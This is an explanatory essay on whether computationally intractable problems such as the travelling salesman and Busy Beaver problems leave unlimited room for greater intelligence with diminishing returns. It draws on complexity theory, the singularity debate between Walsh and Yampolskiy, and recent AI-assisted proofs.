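# Computational intractability as unlimited room for improvement with diminishing returns

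## What the claim and the reply say

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems, and how fast those requirements grow as the problems get larger. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the known requirements grow so fast that no computer can handle more than modest cases. Writers on artificial intelligence have drawn two seemingly opposed lessons from these problems. One is that they leave endless room for greater intelligence, because however capable an agent (a person, a program, a company) becomes, there will be cases it can't solve. The other is that this room is worth little, because on these problems a large increase in intelligence leads to only a slightly larger solvable case or a slightly better answer.

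### The travelling salesman

The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to its start, given the distance between each pair of cities. The problem is the general question, while a particular list, say 50 cities with their distances, is an instance of it. The number of cities, written n, is the size of the instance. The question dates from the 19th century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, and versions of it turn up in logistics, microchip manufacture and X-ray crystallography.

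The obvious method is to measure every tour and keep the shortest. A tour is a loop, so the starting city does not matter and can be fixed. With five cities, there are four choices for the next stop, three for the one after, then two, then one, which makes 24 orders. Each loop appears twice among them, once in each direction, so there are 12 different tours. For n cities, the count is (n − 1)!/2, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Ten cities give 181,440 tours, which a laptop can measure in a moment. Thirty cities give about 4.4 × 10³⁰. A machine that measured a billion tours a second would need about 140 trillion years, roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe.

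Instances of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. If thirty cities are spaced evenly around a circle, the shortest tour follows the circle, but if they are scattered over a map, nobody can find the shortest tour just by looking. Theorists usually deal with this by taking the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines a method's running time at size n as the largest number of basic steps it takes on any input of that size. A method is efficient, or polynomial-time, if its worst-case running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. This convention is rough, since a method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would count as efficient and be useless, but trying every tour clearly doesn't meet it.

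### NP, PSPACE and the undecidable

Suppose the salesman asks only whether there is a tour of at most 1,000 kilometres. Nobody knows an efficient method that always answers this, but anyone who is given such a tour can add up the distances and confirm that it is short enough. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that an efficient method can check.

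A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard. Its answer is also harder to check than the answer to the question about 1,000 kilometres, because a tour doesn't come with a quick proof that no shorter one exists. In his blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow counts tens of thousands of problems in NP that theorists can convert into one another, so that a fast method for one would give fast methods for all.

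PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in 1980 that one such problem is deciding whether black can force a win from a given position in Go, when the board is n lines by n and the game ends after n² rounds. Even checking a yes answer looks hard, because the evidence has to include a good reply to everything white might do.

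An undecidable problem has no algorithm that answers every instance correctly, no matter how long it runs. The classic example is determining whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running.

Mathematicians have proved that undecidable problems have no general algorithm, but not that the travelling salesman problem lacks an efficient one. Whether P, the class of problems with efficient algorithms, equals NP was still open on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. A few days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a related conjecture about computing polynomials using only additions and multiplications. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not carry over to P and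 NP, because such algebraic computations may be much weaker than ordinary ones. Experts disagree about how soon P versus NP will be settled. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", but a week later Computational Complexity published Fortnow's view that he will not live to see one, from human or machine.

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, so every statement that an NP-hard problem is intractable implicitly assumes it. Calling a PSPACE-complete problem intractable likewise assumes that P ≠ PSPACE, which is also unproven. That is the safer assumption, because PSPACE contains all of NP, so a proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE. Settling whether P equals NP might not change much in practice. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, and P could also differ from NP while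 existing solvers handle the instances people care about.

One stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, has already proved false. Many theorists had worked from it since 1999. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, needs at least bⁿ steps for some fixed b above 1. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats every such bound once n is large enough. The algorithm does not improve on the best exact algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which still take roughly 2ⁿ time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But it is a reason not to write, as people used to, that NP-hard problems must take exponential time.

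### Two claims

The first claim is that no agent ever exhausts these problems, meaning that none reaches the best possible performance on every instance with feasible computing resources. Agents do exhaust some tasks. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives the example of checkers, which computers have solved, so no better player is possible. But that result is for the ordinary board, which makes checkers a single finite game. When the board can be arbitrarily large, checkers is one of the hard problems, as Go is.

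Every agent fails on some instance, but that instance can differ from agent to agent. For example, any list of 1,000 cities has a shortest tour, and a program that had stored that tour could print it immediately. The headroom, meaning the gap between the best performance so far and the best possible, comes from the endless supply of further instances.

In this bare form the claim is also a little too easy, because every finite machine fails even at sorting if the list is longer than its memory. With intractable problems, the failure comes at much smaller input sizes. A laptop can sort a hundred million names, but it can't find the shortest tour of thirty cities by trying every possible tour.

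The second claim is that each increase in intelligence improves performance on these problems less than the one before. The improvement may be in the size of the largest instance the agent can solve exactly, or in the quality of its answers on larger instances.

Room for improvement can be unlimited even if returns diminish, though people tend to offer the second claim as a rebuttal of the first. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps to solve an instance of size n, an agent that can run C steps can solve instances up to size n = log₂ C. About a thousand steps are enough for size 10, a million for size 20 and a billion for size 30. The logarithm has no upper limit, so the solvable size can keep growing as C grows, but going from 20 to 30 takes about a thousand times as many extra steps as going from 10 to 20.

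Quality has a ceiling, because no tour is shorter than the shortest. Suppose one scores an answer by dividing the length of the shortest tour by the length of the tour found, so that 1 is perfect, and suppose that after k units of effort the average score is 1 − 1/k. It is 0.9 after ten units, 0.99 after a hundred and 0.999 after a thousand. The score improves for ever without reaching 1, and all the improvement still to come after the hundredth unit adds up to one per cent. (On a single instance the improvement does end, since the number of tours is finite. It can go on for ever only across instances of growing size.)

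So there may be infinitely many improvements left and still little to gain from them. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that an AI system could improve itself without end and yet never more than double its intelligence, if each gain is half the last. Yampolskiy answers with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms also shrink towards zero but whose sum eventually exceeds any number. The sum grows slowly, first exceeding 10 at the 12,367th term. Both series show diminishing returns, but they differ in how quickly the gains shrink, which the term "diminishing returns" doesn't specify.

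It also leaves out the unit for counting computing power. In the example with 2ⁿ steps, each extra step gains less than the one before, but each doubling of the steps gains one more city. Someone who counts computing power in doublings will therefore see steady returns. Walsh raises the same point as a "quibble" about exponential growth in intelligence, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

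### Walsh's argument from complexity

Walsh argued against the technological singularity, which he defined as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, but doubted that this exponential growth would occur. Computational complexity is the last of his six arguments and takes up a single paragraph.

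Walsh's argument assumes that AI runs on traditional computers. On such computers, even exponential growth in performance is too slow for an algorithm whose running time grows faster than exponentially, and no amount of growth makes an undecidable problem decidable. Walsh therefore concludes that complexity is likely to limit AI's performance on many problems.

Trying every tour is one of these faster-than-exponential algorithms. Going from 30 cities to 31 multiplies the number of tours by 30, so a machine whose speed doubles every year needs about five years to handle the extra city. Going from 100 to 101 takes nearly seven. The limit keeps rising, but more and more slowly, which is the second claim. Walsh's remark about undecidable problems supports the first claim, and he does not separate the two claims in his paragraph.

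He then concedes that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that much of AI consists of heuristics, methods that usually give good answers without any guarantee, for problems that are intractable in the worst case. This concession weakens his argument considerably, and more now than in 2016. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow remarks that, apart from codebreaking, examples of real-world problems that still need P = NP are running out.

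Walsh then partly withdraws the concession. He writes that heuristics have fundamental limits too, and that there will be classes of problems that even a superhuman intelligence "cannot solve well, even approximately". He cites no theorem for this. Theorems of roughly that kind exist for particular NP-hard problems, many of them assuming P ≠ NP, but they limit the quality that an efficient method can guarantee on every instance. Walsh's own concession applies to these worst-case limits too, since a heuristic that guarantees nothing may still do well on the instances that come up in practice, though how well has to be measured.

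### What "more intelligence" can mean

Yampolskiy made a stronger claim in an earlier paper, which he quotes in his reply to Walsh. He wrote that if P ≠ NP, certain classes of problems will always remain only approximately solvable, and any better solutions will come from additional hardware, "not higher intelligence". Whether this is right depends on which of at least three meanings "intelligence" has in this debate, and the thirty-city example is enough to distinguish them.

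It can mean running the same method for more steps, either on a faster machine or for longer. A machine a thousand times faster than the one above would still take 140 billion years to check all the tours of thirty cities, which is too long to be useful.

It can mean a better algorithm. Since the 1960s computer scientists have known a method that builds up from small groups of cities. For each group, and each city in it that could come last, the method keeps only the shortest route, because no best tour could contain a longer one. This takes on the order of n² × 2ⁿ steps, about a trillion for thirty cities, and the original machine, at a billion steps a second, would finish in roughly a quarter of an hour. Trying every tour in the same time would require the hardware to double in speed about 62 times. Yampolskiy's sentence is therefore too strong. P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time method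 for finding the shortest tour, but it would not rule out methods that are slower than polynomial time and still much faster than trying all (n − 1)!/2 tours.

It can also mean choosing a better problem to solve. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists this among the ways around a hardness result. A delivery firm might divide the thirty cities among three vans, ten to each. Trying every tour now means measuring 3 × 181,440 of them, which takes the machine about half a millisecond. The firm can then deliver its parcels, though it has not solved its original problem, and the three routes together may well be longer than the single best tour.

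Hardness theorems apply to these three very unequally. A hardness theorem covers every algorithm for a fixed problem, including undiscovered ones, so it limits what computing steps and better algorithms can achieve together, but it doesn't limit an agent that can switch to a different problem. The second claim is best supported for computing steps, because once a method's running time is known, anyone can calculate how much larger an input it can handle with a given number of extra steps. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much the next algorithm will help.

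## Solvable problems that never become cheap

Addition has infinitely many instances, yet schoolchildren learn one method that works on all of them and needs only about n steps for two n-digit numbers. A cleverer agent could hardly do better, since just reading the digits takes that long. So having infinitely many instances does not by itself create room for improvement. Whatever program an agent runs, and whatever its time limit, there must also be instances on which it fails and on which an agent with more time would succeed.

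### The time hierarchy theorem

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that for every time limit, there are solvable problems that no program can solve within it. Stearns and F. C. Hennie sharpened the result a year later. For any function f(n) that is at least as large as n and that a computer can calculate in about f(n) steps, such as n², n³ or 2ⁿ, there is a yes-or-no problem that some program solves in about f(n) × log f(n) steps, but that no program solves in a number of steps that grows more slowly than f(n). This is the time hierarchy theorem, and it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. For example, it implies that some problem can be solved in n⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps but not in n⁴⁹⁹⁹.

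The proof constructs a program that disagrees with every faster program. Suppose the two limits are n² and n³. A program is a piece of text, so one can give a program its own text as input. The new program, D, takes as input the text of some program M, n characters long, and works as follows:

1. D sets a counter to n³.
2. D simulates M running on M's own text, and counts down with every step of its own work.
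3. If M gives an answer before the counter reaches zero, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise D answers no.

D always stops after about n³ steps, so the problem it solves is solvable within that limit. Now suppose that some program Q solved the same problem in only n² steps. Give D the text of Q. Simulating one step of Q costs D more than one step, so the whole simulation takes on the order of n² × log n steps, which for a long text is still far below n³. D therefore gets to the end of Q's run and reverses its answer. But Q was supposed to agree with D on every input, including this one, so there is no such Q. (If Q's text is too short for the simulation to fit, one can lengthen it with comments that have no effect on what Q does.)

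The comments also show that Q fails on infinitely many inputs, since it gives the wrong answer on every sufficiently long version of its own text. One could store the right answers to the first thousand, like the program with the memorised tour, but the result would be a new program that fails on long versions of itself. The same is true of a program that learns or rewrites itself, provided that all its work on an input fits into n² steps.

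The question that D answers has no practical use, but there are more natural problems in EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in at most 2 to the power nᵏ steps, for some fixed k. By the time hierarchy theorem, some of these are outside P. An EXPTIME-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for all the others. The theorem rules this out, so EXPTIME-complete problems will never have an efficient solution, even if P turns out to equal NP. One such problem is to decide whether a given program stops within T steps. A T of nearly 10³⁰ takes only thirty digits to write, and in general no method is much faster than running the program. Another is to decide who wins from a given position in chess, extended to an n × n board, as Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981.

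### Why the proof does not reach the salesman

The travelling salesman problem has no comparable guarantee. P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside EXPTIME. The theorem shows that P and EXPTIME differ, so at least one of the last three classes must be larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. The hardness of the travelling salesman problem and of the NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP) therefore still depends on the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP, and the hardness of PSPACE-complete problems depends on the unproven assumption that P ≠ PSPACE.

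D's trick doesn't carry over directly, for a formal reason. Suppose that every program can consult the same black box, which answers questions of some fixed kind in a single step. The proof above still works, because D can consult the box whenever M does. But in 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one box with which P equals NP and another with which they differ. An argument that works the same way with every box therefore can't settle whether P equals NP. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) gives this limit as its example of a formal barrier.

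A proof that P ≠ NP may still use a diagonal argument. Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both recent proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with one, after a difficult step that shortens the computation. He lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent when the exponential time hypothesis was disproved, then raised it to 96 because of these proofs. Fortnow, who is equally sure that P ≠ NP, writes in Computational Complexity that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm, including a neural network with any setting of its weights, fails on some problem in NP.

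There is partial progress on time and memory. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's October results, lists a way to simulate one-tape Turing machines, the simplest theoretical computers, using memory that grows only as about the two-fifths power of their running time. Some problems solvable with about n units of memory therefore take such a machine nearly n²·⁵ steps. A proof of P ≠ PSPACE would have to show that for some such problem, no fixed power of n steps is enough on any ordinary computer.

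### Quantified formulas and plans

The standard PSPACE-complete problem is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. It extends 3-SAT, which asks only whether some values make a formula true, by putting either "there is" or "for every" in front of each variable. The order matters. Suppose the condition is that exactly one of x and y is true. For every y there is an x that satisfies it, namely the opposite of y, but no single x satisfies it for every y. One can read such a formula as a game in which two players set the variables in turn, one trying to make the condition true and the other false. In this example, the player who moves last can always win.

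Deciding a formula takes little memory. A computer can try both values of the first variable, for each of them both values of the second, and so on, erasing each combination after checking it. It goes through up to 2ⁿ combinations but needs to store only one at a time, along with a few intermediate results.

Conversely, every computation that uses little memory translates into a short quantified formula. A memory of m bits has 2ᵐ possible states, so a computation that ever answers yes does so within 2ᵐ steps, because otherwise it would repeat a state and loop forever. It gets from the first state to the last in that time if there is a middle state such that, for every half, it covers that half within 2ᵐ⁻¹ steps. The halves can be split in the same way, and after m rounds each piece is a single step, which a small formula can check. Each round adds one "there is", one "for every" and on the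 order of m symbols, so the whole formula is about m² symbols long, although the computation may last 2ᵐ steps. An efficient method for deciding quantified formulas would therefore give one for every problem in PSPACE.

Planning is equally hard. In the textbook version, n yes-or-no facts describe the world (the gate is open, crate 4 is in the second van), and each action requires some facts and changes others. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions leads from the starting facts to the goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this is PSPACE-complete. Plans can be extremely long because n facts allow 2ⁿ situations. For example, the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, takes over a billion moves with 30 discs. It has a simple rule for finding the next move, but nobody knows such a rule for some other planning puzzles.

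An agent may be unable to tell how good it is. It is easy to check that a tour is shorter than a given length, but harder to check that a player can win a formula game. The obvious proof lists a reply to everything the opponent might do, which takes about a million lines of play if the opponent sets 20 variables. Nobody knows a form of proof that is short for every formula, and if one existed, NP would equal PSPACE. Similarly, if a program beat every known opponent at Go on a very large board, its results wouldn't show how close it was to perfect play.

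However, PSPACE equals IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) mentions. In such a proof, a checker with modest computing power verifies a much stronger party's claim by questioning it. The checker turns the formula into a polynomial and asks about it at random points, where a false claim almost certainly leads to a contradiction. But the stronger party must be able to solve the problem to answer the questions. A weak player could use this method to verify a perfect player's claims, but it doesn't help the best player so far, who has no stronger player to question.

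### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of researchers in the West, published a result in 1973 that seems to limit the room for better algorithms. He described a single short program that solves every search problem in NP with a running time within a constant factor of the fastest program for that problem, even if nobody has written the fastest program yet. A search problem here asks for the solution itself, such as a tour of at most 1,000 kilometres, and an efficient method can check that solution.

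Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes how it works:

1. List all possible programs, each written as a string of bits.
2. Run them all in parallel, and give a program of l bits a fraction 1/2ˡ of the time.
3. Whenever a program prints something, check whether it is a solution.
4. Stop at the first output that passes.

Most of these programs are gibberish, and many never stop, but the search still works because it checks every answer and limits each program to its share of the time. Suppose the best program for finding tours is l bits long and needs t steps on some instance, including the check. It gets one step in every 2ˡ, so universal search finishes within about 2ˡ × t steps. The factor 2ˡ is the same however many cities there are, and theorists usually ignore constant factors when they compare running times. If P = NP, Levin's program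 is already an efficient method for finding a short enough tour whenever one exists.

If there is no such tour, universal search runs forever. It also needs a quick way to check answers, which rules out quantified formulas. Hutter devised an algorithm for these cases. It starts with any correct method, however slow, and spends a tenth of its time searching for formal proofs that another program gives the same results within a stated time bound. It spends another tenth computing those bounds for the given input, and the rest running the program with the lowest bound found so far. For any program with such a proof, Hutter's algorithm takes at most five times the proved bound, plus a constant multiple of the time needed to compute that bound and a fixed amount of time to find the proof.

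Intelligence can then improve only the constants, which are astronomically large. Universal search needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, for each step of a 100-bit program, which is as long as about 12 characters of text. At a billion steps a second, that takes 40 trillion years, and working solvers run to thousands of lines. If the best program for finding tours had 1,000 bits and ran almost instantly, universal search would still be slower than trying every tour for up to about 170 cities, by which point both would need more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter's fixed cost also roughly doubles with every extra bit in the proof. He warns about the convention of ignoring constants, under which 10⁴² counts as one.

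*The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (Trevisan, 2010) studied whether the overhead of universal search could grow polynomially with the length of the program instead of exponentially. If a search could guarantee this on every instance, P would equal NP. Every instance with a solution has a program that just prints the solution. This program is barely longer than the solution and runs quickly, so a search with polynomial overhead would find it in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, then, the overhead of any universal search with a guarantee on every instance must grow faster than polynomially.

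Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He argues in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022) that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees and yet prove hard theorems, so they must contain some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. In his version of the search, every wasted bit in the description of a solution doubles the time, so the brain would need a language in which good ideas are very short. He calls this "just a feeling". It is weak evidence, because people notice the theorems they manage to prove and, as Levin also says, they start from centuries of other people's work.

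That earlier work matters because universal search need not divide its time among programs by length alone. *The New AI* gives the slowdown as 1/P(p), where P(p) is the probability the search assigns in advance to the best program p. If an agent has learned enough to give the right program a thousandth of its time, the search is slowed by a factor of a thousand, whatever the program's length. In the experiments in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, reusing solutions to earlier problems made universal search 1,000 times faster, which is the same speedup as shortening the program by only about ten bits. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) applies Levin's bound to AI agents facing unfamiliar tasks, where the same exponential factor separates a general solver from one designed for the task.

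Levin has tried to draw attention to the open question of whether the constant factors can keep improving without end. One example is the NP-complete problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. For every algorithm that solves it, there may be another that is ten times faster on infinitely many networks. Or there may be one algorithm that no other beats by that factor on infinitely many networks.

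### Problems with no fastest algorithm

In 1967, Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest algorithm. His speed-up theorem shows that for any computable amount of speed-up, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that is faster by that amount on all but finitely many inputs. The speed-up can be far more than a constant factor, for example from t steps to log t steps. The faster program can be replaced in the same way, and this can be repeated without end.

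This doesn't contradict Levin, because Blum's problems are not search problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. It doesn't contradict Hutter either, because his algorithm is compared only with programs that come with a proof of correctness and a time bound. Hutter notes that the sequence of ever faster programs is incomputable, so no agent can produce it by following a fixed procedure.

Blum's theorem is the clearest case of unlimited room for better algorithms, but it is hard to see a practical use for it. Blum constructed the problems to allow endless speed-ups, and they are extraordinarily slow to solve. To allow repeated speed-ups from t to log t, the running time at size n has to be roughly a tower of n twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), and each better program removes another two from the tower. A tower of five twos already exceeds 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰. Each better program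 is also guaranteed to be faster only on all but finitely many inputs, and those exceptions may include every input that anyone could ever write down.

In all of these cases, even Blum's, a complete method already exists. Anyone can decide a quantified formula by trying all the values, or solve chess on a large finite board by working backwards from the final positions. A more capable agent can work faster and so solve larger instances, but those instances were already solvable in principle. This room for improvement is certain for EXPTIME-complete problems, while for the travelling salesman problem it depends on P ≠ NP. An agent with unlimited time would lack a complete method only for undecidable problems.

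## Problems that no single method can settle

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Anyone can discover that a program stops by running it for long enough. But if the program runs forever, watching it never rules out that it will stop at the next step. Showing that it never stops requires a proof, and no method can find one for every such program, even with unlimited time.

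### Why no program decides halting

The argument goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. It resembles the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, but without a time limit. Suppose that a program H takes the text of any program P, always finishes, and correctly answers whether P stops when it runs on its own text. One could then write a contrary program K:

1. K takes the text of a program P and runs H on it.
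2. If H answers that P stops, K goes into an endless loop.
3. If H answers that P runs forever, K stops at once.

When K runs on its own text, K loops forever if H answers that K stops, and K stops if H answers that K runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

An agent can avoid being wrong by sometimes giving no answer. Let A be a program that is never wrong about whether other programs halt but may give no answer. A's contrary program runs A on the contrary program's own code, stops if A answers "runs forever", and otherwise keeps going. Either answer from A would be wrong, so A gives neither, and the contrary program runs forever. A can't report this, even though the contrary program is only a few lines longer than A.

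If another agent, B, knows that A is never wrong, B can use the reasoning in the last paragraph to conclude that A's contrary program runs forever. A can follow the same reasoning but can't accept the premise that it is never wrong, because it would then announce the conclusion and be wrong. But B is also a program and has its own contrary program. A third agent could settle whether that one runs forever if it knew that B was reliable.

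Storing the missing answer, learning and self-modification don't remove the problem, just as they don't when there is a time limit. But the argument doesn't cover information that A receives from outside, and it applies to a person only if some program could reproduce that person's answers.

### The Busy Beaver

The Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, produces hard halting questions that nobody designed. A contrary program, by contrast, is artificial, and an agent might never face a question about one unless somebody built it for that purpose.

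The busy beaver function, BB(n), concerns Turing machines with an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1. The machine reads one cell at a time and is always in one of n states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives either the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or an instruction to halt. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually halts when started on a tape of zeros.

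No program can compute BB(n) for every n. Anyone with such a program could decide whether any n-state machine halts, by running the machine for BB(n) steps and checking whether it was still going. People can still find individual values. Radó gave BB(1) = 1 and BB(2) = 6, Shen Lin's 1963 doctoral thesis added BB(3) = 21, and Allen Brady published BB(4) = 107 in 1983. Radó had called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and in 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

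In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, which became the candidate for the fifth Busy Beaver value. Proving that this is the record requires showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. An online collaboration began working on this in 2022 and grew to hundreds of people, most of them outside universities. In spring 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain the proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*.

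### How the five-state machines fell

There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables, but many differ only in the names of the states or in entries the machine never reaches. Removing these repeats leaves 181,385,789 machines. The proof applies a sequence of methods, each to the machines that the earlier ones did not settle. The counts below follow the slightly simplified sequence that Blanchard and colleagues give.

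| Method | Machines settled | Machines left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short runs and loop detection | 175,373,810 | 6,011,979 |
| Short strings on the tape (n-grams) | 6,005,142 | 6,837 |
| Repeated words on the tape | 6,577 | 260 |
| Finite automata | 23 | 237 |
| Weighted automata | 17 | 220 |
| Runs of up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 37 |
| Individual proofs | 13 | 24 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |

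Loop detection identifies machines that return to an earlier configuration, or to the same one shifted along the tape. The next four methods look for a set of configurations that contains the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine can never leave. They differ in how they describe the set. The n-gram method, for example, describes it only by the short strings of symbols that can occur on the tape.

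Returns fall steeply when measured by the number of machines settled. The first method settles 96.7 per cent of the list, and the first three together leave 260 machines, about one in 700,000. Most of these only needed a longer run, but the 13 individual proofs were hard work. The proof for a machine called Skelet #17 takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq, and another machine, Skelet #1, enters its loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

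Some of this fall comes from the order of the methods. Finite automata can describe every set that the n-gram method can describe, and many more, so in principle they could have settled the six million machines in the second row. They settled only 23 because the earlier methods had left few machines unsettled. The table measures the gain from adding a more general method after simpler ones have run, and that gain is small. But the theorem required settling every machine. The proof appeared in stages, first with 82 machines unsettled and then with one, and 47,176,870 was only a lower bound for BB(5) until that last machine was settled.

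The number of states also matters. The same first three methods settle all 858,909 four-state machines in the corresponding list. Adding a fifth state made the list about 211 times as long and brought in machines that needed new kinds of argument.

### Six states

Some six-state machines halt only after too many steps to simulate one by one. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the record for BB(6) rose from 436 steps in 1964 to a tower of more than 15 tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on) in 2022. That number has more digits than the universe has atoms, as Quanta Magazine (2025) explains. In June 2025 mxdys found a machine that runs for more steps than a tower of 11 million tens, and nine days later broke that record too. The newest bound is a tower of tens whose height is a second such tower, whose height is a third tower of about eight tens.

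An agent would gain little from computing steps alone. Suppose it could only run machines, and somebody had told it when to give up on each one. With C steps it could settle every size n for which BB(n) is at most C. For a method that needs 2ⁿ steps, the solvable size was log₂ C. BB(n) eventually outgrows every computable function, so here the solvable size grows more slowly than log C, log log C, and any other computable function that rises without limit. About 47 million steps are enough for n = 5, but no physical computer will ever run the number needed for n = 6.

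Proofs can replace those steps, so the work on BB(6) consists largely of proving that machines never halt. Contributors have settled all but roughly a thousand of the about 33 billion machines on the list, and they call the remaining ones holdouts. The exact number of holdouts depends on the counting rule. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki gave an informal count of 998 and a list by mxdys with 1,303 machines, or 608 if equivalent machines count once.

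In this work, a new method settled a much larger share of holdouts than extra computing power did. One contributor ran existing software on 2,728 holdouts with much more generous limits and settled 11 of them, or 0.4 per cent. Later mxdys wrote a new version of the finite-automata method, which settled 113 of 1,534, or 7 per cent, on its first use. The comparison is rough because the lists differ and every machine on them had already survived the existing software, though the latter is usual for problems at a frontier.

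Some holdouts look hard for mathematical reasons. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces x by 3x/2 if x is even and by (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40. It halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that the probability of this has over 224 million zeros after the decimal point, but nobody can prove that it won't happen. The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. In the tradition of Radó and Brady, Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6).

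AI systems did a good part of this work in 2026. The August issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports 65 solved holdouts, and the September issue attributes a clear rise in solved machines largely to AI solvers. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that runs a machine, looks for patterns on its tape, and has a Gemini model guess rules that cover many steps at once. The system then proves the rules in Lean, another proof checker. For each of eleven holdouts that had no documented analysis, it showed that the machine halts exactly if a short arithmetic rule reaches a certain result, a question like Antihydra's. Nobody knows whether any of the eleven halts, so they are better understood but the number of holdouts hasn't changed.

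Dos Santos and colleagues expect the Busy Beaver problem to keep supplying problems "beyond the reach of any given algorithm", however sophisticated AI becomes. This is the exact form of the first claim, since it concerns each algorithm separately.

### What a set of axioms can settle

Proving that a machine never halts requires axioms, and any given set of axioms fails for some machines. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is the standard set, and most of ordinary mathematics follows from it. One can build a machine that goes through all possible proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts. But Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so ZF can't prove that this machine never halts. It therefore can't prove the value of BB(n) when n is the size of this machine.

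Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF can't settle, with 7,910 states. Others reduced the number to 432 by August 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, and between 11 and 21 October 2026 four contributors reduced it to 215, three of them with help from ChatGPT or Claude. The smallest machine whose behaviour ZF can't settle has between 6 and 215 states, because the proof for five states needs nothing beyond ZF. After the records of June 2025, Aaronson wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his guess for this minimum.

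An agent that adds the axiom "ZF is consistent" can settle the 215-state machine at once, but there is then another machine that it can't settle with the enlarged theory. The same is true of much stronger theories. In February 2026, a contributor built such a machine with 493 states for a theory that adds very large infinite sets to ZF.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin measured how much a given quantity of axioms can settle. The halting probability, Ω, is the chance that a program eventually halts if its bits are chosen by coin toss until the program is complete. Chaitin (2003), in *From Philosophy to Program Size*, explains that the first N binary digits of Ω are enough to determine whether each program of up to N bits halts. One runs all programs in parallel and adds 1/2ˡ to a total whenever a program of l bits halts. Once the total reaches the value given by those N digits, no other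 program of up to N bits can halt, because it would push the total above Ω.

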